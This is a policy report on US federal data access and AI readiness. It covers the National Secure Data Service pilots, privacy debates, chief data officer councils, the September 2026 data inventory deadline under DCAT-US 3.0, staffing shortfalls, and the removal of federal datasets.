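The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Demonstration Projects* page counts nearly 40 projects, about 60% of them complete. Many are studies or software tools. The results that matter most for restricted data are in the center's *core features and prototypes*:

- Two pilots successfully linked records with privacy-preserving methods. In a typical version, each agency turns names and birth dates into codes using the same secret key, and a program matches the codes without seeing the names.
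- Other pilots produced synthetic datasets, in which artificial records imitate the patterns in the real ones. Researchers can use these to write and test their code before applying for the originals.
- A test of secure multiparty computation was under way with data from a government agency and the private sector. This method lets two organizations calculate a joint result, such as the average pay of people who appear in both their files, without showing each other the files.

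These results show that the methods can work on selected projects with willing partners. They provide less evidence about whether hundreds of researchers could use the methods routinely. The center's summary does not include error rates for the matching.

#### The portal

America's DataHub Consortium's leaflet *The National Secure Data Service* (July 2026) still marked the service "coming soon", and the center's *About the NSDS* page describes the website in the future tense. The service may still be on schedule, since Madray's 2024 timetable gave August 2027 as the expected date for the first public version. The application website that opened in June is a separate system, though supporters call both a "front door" to federal data. The center hopes to connect the two.

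Much of what the portal will offer concerns open data. America's DataHub Consortium's *NSDS Navigator* (2026) describes the portal's main feature, the Navigator, as a chatbot that answers questions with estimates from statistical agencies' websites, with human experts available for help. Other tools would help agencies make their web pages easier for AI systems to read. These tools are worthwhile, but they don't provide access to restricted records.

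#### What NSF has built for secure AI work

The Secure Compute Environment is therefore NSF's main progress on the plan's request. It can link records and offers access to the high-performance computing that training a model would need. The center describes it more cautiously than NORC does, as a prototype under evaluation. None of the published results describes an AI model that researchers trained there on restricted data.

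NSF's larger AI investments in 2026 had broader aims. In July it announced $83 million for research data systems (National Science Foundation, *NSF announces $83M investment in integrated data systems and services*). In September it launched an operations center to give researchers more computing power and other resources for AI (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*). The Energy Department's Genesis platform is its nearest equivalent to the plan's secure environment.

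### Privacy and the information-silos order

The Data Foundation, which had called the OMB rules overdue, argues that they can break down silos while keeping privacy protections. It also praised the National Secure Data Service for sharing data securely. The statute supports this view, because the missing rules would include standards for complying with the Privacy Act and risk assessments before public release. The delay has therefore held up protections as well as access.

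The main privacy objection is that people gave their information to one agency for one purpose. A worker whose pay is on file with a benefits agency did not agree to have it matched with health or education records. Linking records can also reveal identities or sensitive details that no single dataset would reveal, known as the mosaic effect, and the linked file is a more attractive target for thieves. Secure environments reduce the risk of theft but do not resolve the lack of consent.

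Public opinion seems to have moved toward the objectors. In polling for the American Statistical Association, the share of adults who tend to trust federal statistics fell from 57% in June 2025 to 52% in September. Support for combining data from different agencies to inform decisions also fell, as did confidence that statistical agencies protect privacy. The polls can't show that data sharing caused the decline, because they cover only three months and the President fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics during that time. Lost trust would still matter, because statistical agencies depend heavily on people agreeing to answer surveys.

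Some of the worry comes from a separate policy, Executive Order 14243, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, which President Trump signed on 20 March 2025, four months before the plan. The order directed agency heads to give designated federal officials full and prompt access to unclassified records, as far as the law allows, and to share and consolidate those records across agencies. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has sued over the pooling of personal records.

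Both policies concern data silos, but they have different purposes. According to the plan's text, as quoted by the Insights Association, a market research trade group, the CIPSEA rules will "lower barriers and break down silos". A statistical agency that obtains the payroll records may use them to calculate how many people on benefits also have jobs, but it may not tell anyone who those people are. A fraud team working under the March order would want their names so it could stop the payments or open a case.

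A benefits agency can send administrative records to a statistical agency, and under CIPSEA the confidential file built from them should not be sent back for enforcement. But the benefits agency keeps its original records, and CIPSEA does not stop it from sharing those with a fraud team. Only the Privacy Act and the benefits agency's own statutes limit that sharing. Blocking the presumption rule would therefore do little to protect people from the March order, although opponents of data pooling could easily see the rule and the order as one program.

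A better reason for concern is that the protection depends on statistical agencies being strong enough to refuse improper requests. Pierson and colleagues found that six of the 13 main statistical agencies had lost at least a third of their staff since January 2025, and that only six had permanent heads in July 2026. They also argued that the Commerce Department's order on noise seems to undermine the Trust Regulation, which leaves decisions about protecting confidential data to the statistical agencies. The American Statistical Association wants Congress and the administration to ensure that nobody can use data collected for statistics in enforcement or regulation. CIPSEA already forbids much of this, but a public commitment from the White House would take little effort and might make the access rules easier to accept.

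## Chief data officers and the CDO Council

A statistical agency can use the presumption of accessibility to request a file only if it knows the file exists. Each agency's chief data officer is responsible for making sure that people can find out what data the agency holds and what the data means. These officers' biggest recent task is to list, by 30 September 2026, every dataset their agencies hold. This task comes from the Evidence Act, not the AI Action Plan.

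### The law and the Council

The Evidence Act requires each agency to have a chief data officer, who cannot be a political appointee. OMB's *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (memorandum M-25-05, 2025) puts that officer in charge of the agency's data inventory and open data. The officer has to rely on the freedom of information officer to judge whether the public could obtain a dataset on request, on the privacy official to check it for personal details, and on the statistical official to check it for confidential statistics.

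The act also set up the CDO Council. The Council's legal basis was to end two years after the Comptroller General, who runs Congress's audit office, reported on its work. That report came out on 15 December 2022, so the Council lapsed on 15 December 2024. *Modernizing Data Practices to Improve Government Act*, a report by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, covers a bill that would have extended the Council, but Congress did not pass the bill in time.

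OMB's *Re-establishing the Chief Data Officer Council* (2025), memorandum M-25-06, brought the Council back on 15 January 2025 under OMB's general authority over federal information. The Council kept its members and its five functions: setting best practices, encouraging agencies to share data, improving evidence for policy, consulting the public about access, and evaluating new technology. Its position is weaker than before because OMB could now abolish it with another memorandum.

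The CDO Council's *Federal Chief Data Officers (CDO) Council Charter* (2025), which its chair signed on 30 September, does not mention AI-ready data. It sets goals of helping agencies carry out the Evidence Act and M-25-05 and leading on data governance in line with the administration's priorities. It mentions AI only in the list of members, which includes a non-voting representative of the chief AI officers.

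The Council's working groups handle its work on AI-ready data. According to the CDO Council, its Data-Driven Government group promotes staff training and the secure sharing of AI-ready data between agencies, while its Customer Experience group works on connecting government data to AI. These descriptions include no deadlines or definition of "AI-ready". The charter requires every working group to have measurable goals and deadlines, so the groups may have set some internally.

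### Working with the chief AI officers

The plan gave the Chief AI Officer Council the lead on AI adoption, with the CDO Council as one of its partners, but it was unclear at the time whether the lead council was active. MeriTalk searched for its status, functions and members and found nothing, and OMB did not reply to a question about it. However, OMB had already committed, in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, to convene and chair a council on AI, which Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* described as a continuation of the Biden-era council. After the plan's release, OMB confirmed that Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, was now also federal chief AI officer, and MeriTalk expected him to play the lead role on the council.

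Neither council appears able to give agencies orders. The CDO Council can vote on best practices and publish guides, and the Chief AI Officer Council can coordinate how agencies adopt AI, but binding instructions come from OMB, which leads both councils. If the councils disagreed about, for example, whether agencies should adopt a tool before anyone had documented the data for it, OMB would probably have to decide.

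Under M-25-21, each agency's chief AI officer is the agency head's senior adviser on AI and leads risk management, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. ML Strategies notes that OMB encourages chief AI officers to coordinate on data formats, which chief data officers also deal with. Chief AI officers must also work with other officials to ensure that the data used to develop and test custom AI is included in the agency's inventory, which is the chief data officer's responsibility.

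Suppose a health agency wants an AI assistant that answers clinic staff's questions about prenatal visits. The chief AI officer would advise on whether to adopt it and lead the work on its risks. The chief data officer would make sure the visit records were in a usable format and that someone had written down what each column meant. If an undefined column then caused the assistant to give wrong dates, either officer could fairly be blamed.

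Deloitte's *The 2025 Federal CDO Survey*, which presents the results of the Data Foundation's annual survey, found that 30% of chief data officers were also chief AI officers, and 96% worked with their organization's AI leaders at least monthly. The chief data officers still wanted clearer guidance on who has authority over what.

### What was due on 30 September 2026

M-25-05 gave agencies until that date to do the following:

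- list all their data assets in an inventory
- describe them using a new metadata standard, DCAT-US 3.0
- post the inventory at a fixed address on the agency's website
- keep their data in open formats, with public data under an open license
- consult the public about releasing data

A data asset is a logical grouping of structured data, such as a table of grants or a database of images. A database that an agency obtains under a contract can count as a data asset even if a company owns the contents. Data on national security systems is exempt from the inventory. OMB lets agencies delay or skip converting files to open formats if the cost would outweigh the benefit.

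The earlier open data policy required agencies to list only their public data, while a full inventory also covers files that they will never release. The agency publishes a description of such a file but not the file itself, and it may redact parts of the description that it could withhold under the Freedom of Information Act. Kirsten Dalboe, the CDO Council's chair, told FedScoop that many agencies had done less cataloging of non-public data and now had to rethink their process.

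#### The metadata standard

DCAT-US 3.0 is the American version of a vocabulary from the World Wide Web Consortium, a web standards body. It fixes the name and meaning of each field, so software that can read one agency's catalog can read them all. Agencies had used the previous version since 2014. The new one can group the yearly editions of a survey into a series and describe services that let programs request data directly.

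M-25-05 gave the CDO Council and its statistical counterpart 180 days, until July 2025, to update the standard. According to the CDO Council's *DCAT-US Schema 3.0 Is Published!*, the official version did not appear until 1 May 2026, leaving agencies five months before their deadline. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the federal catalog at Data.gov, also offers an inventory tool. GSA's *DCAT-US 3 Schedule, Maintenance, and Release Plan* (2026) shows that in mid-November, after the deadline, GSA was still planning to add support for the new standard to the tool in the winter.

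#### The Council's guide

The CDO Council's non-binding, 78-page *DCAT-US v3.0 Schema Implementation Guide* (2026) came out on 21 August, 40 days before the deadline. It sets out five steps for agencies: identify the data, inventory it, sort it by who may see it, submit the descriptions to Data.gov, and keep everything up to date. Agencies should review their entries every year and add each new dataset within 90 days.

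The Council encourages agencies to work in phases, starting with data that is critical, heavily used or required by law. As an example, the guide includes the Social Security Administration's ranking of 13 reasons to give a dataset priority, in which legal mandates come first and AI development comes last. This is one agency's list, but it suggests that not everyone who decides what to catalog first shared the White House's enthusiasm for AI-ready data.

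### An inventory entry, field by field

The health agency's file of prenatal records has a row for each visit, with the patient's name, the diagnosis and a column of dates headed "CDC". It counts as a data asset because it is a table about one subject. The freedom of information officer concludes that the exemption for personal privacy covers all of it, and the agency decides that it cannot release any version, so the file is non-public. If approved researchers could use it, it would be restricted under the guide.

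| Field | What the agency might enter |
|---|---|
| Title | Prenatal visit records |
| Description | Records of visits to agency clinics, used to plan staffing and care |
| Contact | The data office's email address |
| Access rights | Non-public |
| Rights | Not an open government data asset; exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act |
| Access restriction | Fully restricted, citing the privacy exemption |
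| Location | The city and state of the agency's headquarters |
| Dates | When the agency listed the file and last updated it |
| Data dictionary | A link to definitions of the columns, open to authorized staff |

A member of the public could learn from this that the file exists, why it is closed and whom to ask about it, and another agency could learn that there is a file to request.

The last row matters most for AI. Suppose a nurse asks the assistant how many patients have a CDC date in March. Without a definition, the assistant has only a column of dates, and it might count the cases that the clinic reported to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that month. The answer would look plausible. If the column has a definition, the software around the model can look it up and add it to the question: "CDC: calculated date of confinement, the date the baby is due." The model can then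 count the babies due in March, though it could still make a mistake, especially if the dictionary is out of date.

Agencies can easily leave this row blank. The guide's sample entry for a non-public file, a set of GSA security logs, has no data dictionary, and the Council warns that detailed definitions can expose sensitive information. That caution is sensible for security logs, but for the prenatal file, a link that only staff can open would protect the details and still help the assistant.

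Data.gov would not detect the omission, because it checks only that the mandatory fields, such as title and description, are present and correctly formatted. It can therefore accept an entry that falls short of M-25-05. Another item, meant to record decisions about access under CIPSEA, will stay empty at every agency for now, because OMB will not add it to the standard until it issues the secure-access rule it still has to issue.

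### How many agencies met the deadline?

Nobody appears to have published a count. In July, Kim and Marcum's *From Card Catalogs to AI* (2026) predicted that some agencies would miss the deadline because they had lost staff and had little time to adopt the standard. It noted that the Departments of State, Agriculture, and Health and Human Services had already begun. Two weeks before the deadline, Dalboe told FedScoop that listing every data asset by then would "probably be very difficult" and that agencies would probably never finish completely.

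The best available evidence is on a related requirement. M-25-05 also required agencies to publish an open data plan by July 2025 explaining how they would meet their obligations. Ma (2026), in *State of the Evidence Act in 2026*, checked the 24 largest agencies and found that only six had a current plan on 27 October 2026. An agency could have a good inventory and an outdated plan, or the reverse. But three-quarters of these agencies lacked a current plan, which is easier to produce than an inventory, so it seems unlikely that most agencies finished their inventories on time.

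After the deadline, anyone can check an agency's website to see whether the inventory is there and uses the new standard. It is much harder for outsiders to judge whether the inventory is complete, because nothing in it shows which files the agency forgot to list.

### Who is doing the work

Two surveys from 2025 give an idea of how many people are available for this. One is the CDO Council's annual survey of its members, in which 29 agencies took part. Interim officers filled 22% of chief data officer posts, but 80% of respondents had been in their jobs for more than a year, so the group was fairly stable. Agencies with nobody in the post were probably less likely to reply, which would make the results look better than the reality.

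Respondents were primarily responsible for data governance and open data, but had only a limited role in records management and freedom of information requests. This complicates inventories because each entry needs a decision on whether the file is exempt from disclosure, and the chief data officer has to get that decision from another office.

The Data Foundation's sixth survey covers a wider group, including officers in individual bureaus and statistical officials. The share of chief data officers working with five or fewer full-time staff rose from 36% in 2024 to 57% in 2025. Some of that change could come from different people answering each year, but it is consistent with the government-wide job cuts. Some officers said they worried about meeting their legal duties, including those under the OPEN Government Data Act.

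Chief data officers also had less contact with the people who use their data. The share who worked with the general public at least monthly fell from 40% to 28%, and the share who worked with private companies that often fell from 72% to 57%. Deloitte suggests that officers with few staff may have put internal needs first. However, public engagement was one of the items due in September 2026.

Lack of money was the most common complaint, although the share of officers citing it fell from 88% to 67%. Congress has never provided money specifically to carry out the OPEN Government Data Act, according to Kim and Marcum. Ma found that 12 of the 72 posts for chief data officers, evaluation officers and statistical officials at the largest agencies were vacant by October 2026.

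### When half the users are machines

FRED is a free database of economic statistics run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Hart (2026) wrote in *The Fed's 35-year open data bet is a model* that half of FRED's "friends" are now computers, and recommended that other publishers follow the bank's response.

An economist might look at one chart of the unemployment rate, while a program might request thousands of data series and request them again the next day. To serve programs, a publisher needs enough computing capacity, a way for them to request figures without extracting them from web pages, and addresses that don't change. It also needs to date each version of a figure, because agencies often revise their statistics and a chatbot could otherwise quote an old estimate of economic growth as the current one.

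OMB lets agencies set reasonable rate limits for security, but agencies should not use them to block harmless activity such as web scraping and archiving. Where appropriate, they should offer another way to get the data. A single file containing the whole dataset would often be enough, and would spare the agency thousands of separate requests.

Heavy automated use also makes it harder to tell how much a dataset matters. Agencies must publish figures on the use of their public data at least once a year, and these can include access counts. A chatbot could fetch a figure once and repeat it to a million people, while a badly written program could fetch the same figure many times without anyone using it. An agency that used raw counts to decide which datasets to keep could easily cut the wrong one.

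FRED is a slightly optimistic model for the rest of the government, because the regional Federal Reserve banks pay their costs from their own income rather than from annual appropriations by Congress. A chief data officer with four staff could copy some of FRED's methods, but probably couldn't match its level of service. FRED also relies heavily on statistics that other bodies collect, so it can't update a series if the agency that produces it stops the survey.

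### Datasets removed since January 2025

Alder (2026) reported in *Meet the former U.S. data chief taking the ‘Lorax’ approach* that dozens of federal datasets had disappeared under President Trump and that agencies had removed or altered hundreds of categories of data. The figures come from the Federal Data Terminations Tracker, a project of the Federation of American Scientists. Denice Ross, U.S. chief data scientist in the Biden administration, leads the team behind it.

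The two totals measure different things. Ending a survey is a much bigger loss than dropping one question, though dropping a question can still make it impossible to follow a trend. Some datasets would have ended under any president, but Alder reported that many of the changes happened quietly and targeted data at odds with the administration's political aims, and that the loss of federal staff made the problem worse.

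Agencies have given reasons in some of the best-known cases. Health agencies took down web pages and data in early 2025 to comply with the President's order on "gender ideology", and a federal judge made them restore some of it. In May 2025 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration stopped updating its database of billion-dollar weather disasters, citing changed priorities and staffing. In September 2025 the Department of Agriculture ended its annual report on household food insecurity, which it called redundant, costly and politicized. The first two reasons at least describe what happened, but the Department of Agriculture's is a judgment about the report's value, and many researchers who used the report would disagree with it.

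Better metadata can't make up for these losses. The White House's March 2026 request to Congress would pay to make federal datasets AI-ready but would not restart any surveys.

Agencies must give adequate notice before they end a significant information product, and the *DCAT-US v3.0 Schema Implementation Guide* urges them to explain why they are removing a dataset from Data.gov. The Council is concerned that an unexplained removal can look like an attempt to withhold information. Full inventories would make unannounced removals easier to spot, since anyone with a copy of last year's inventory could compare it with this year's. A missing entry would give people a specific dataset to ask about, though it would not prove that the agency had acted improperly, because agencies also delete entries for records they have lawfully destroyed.
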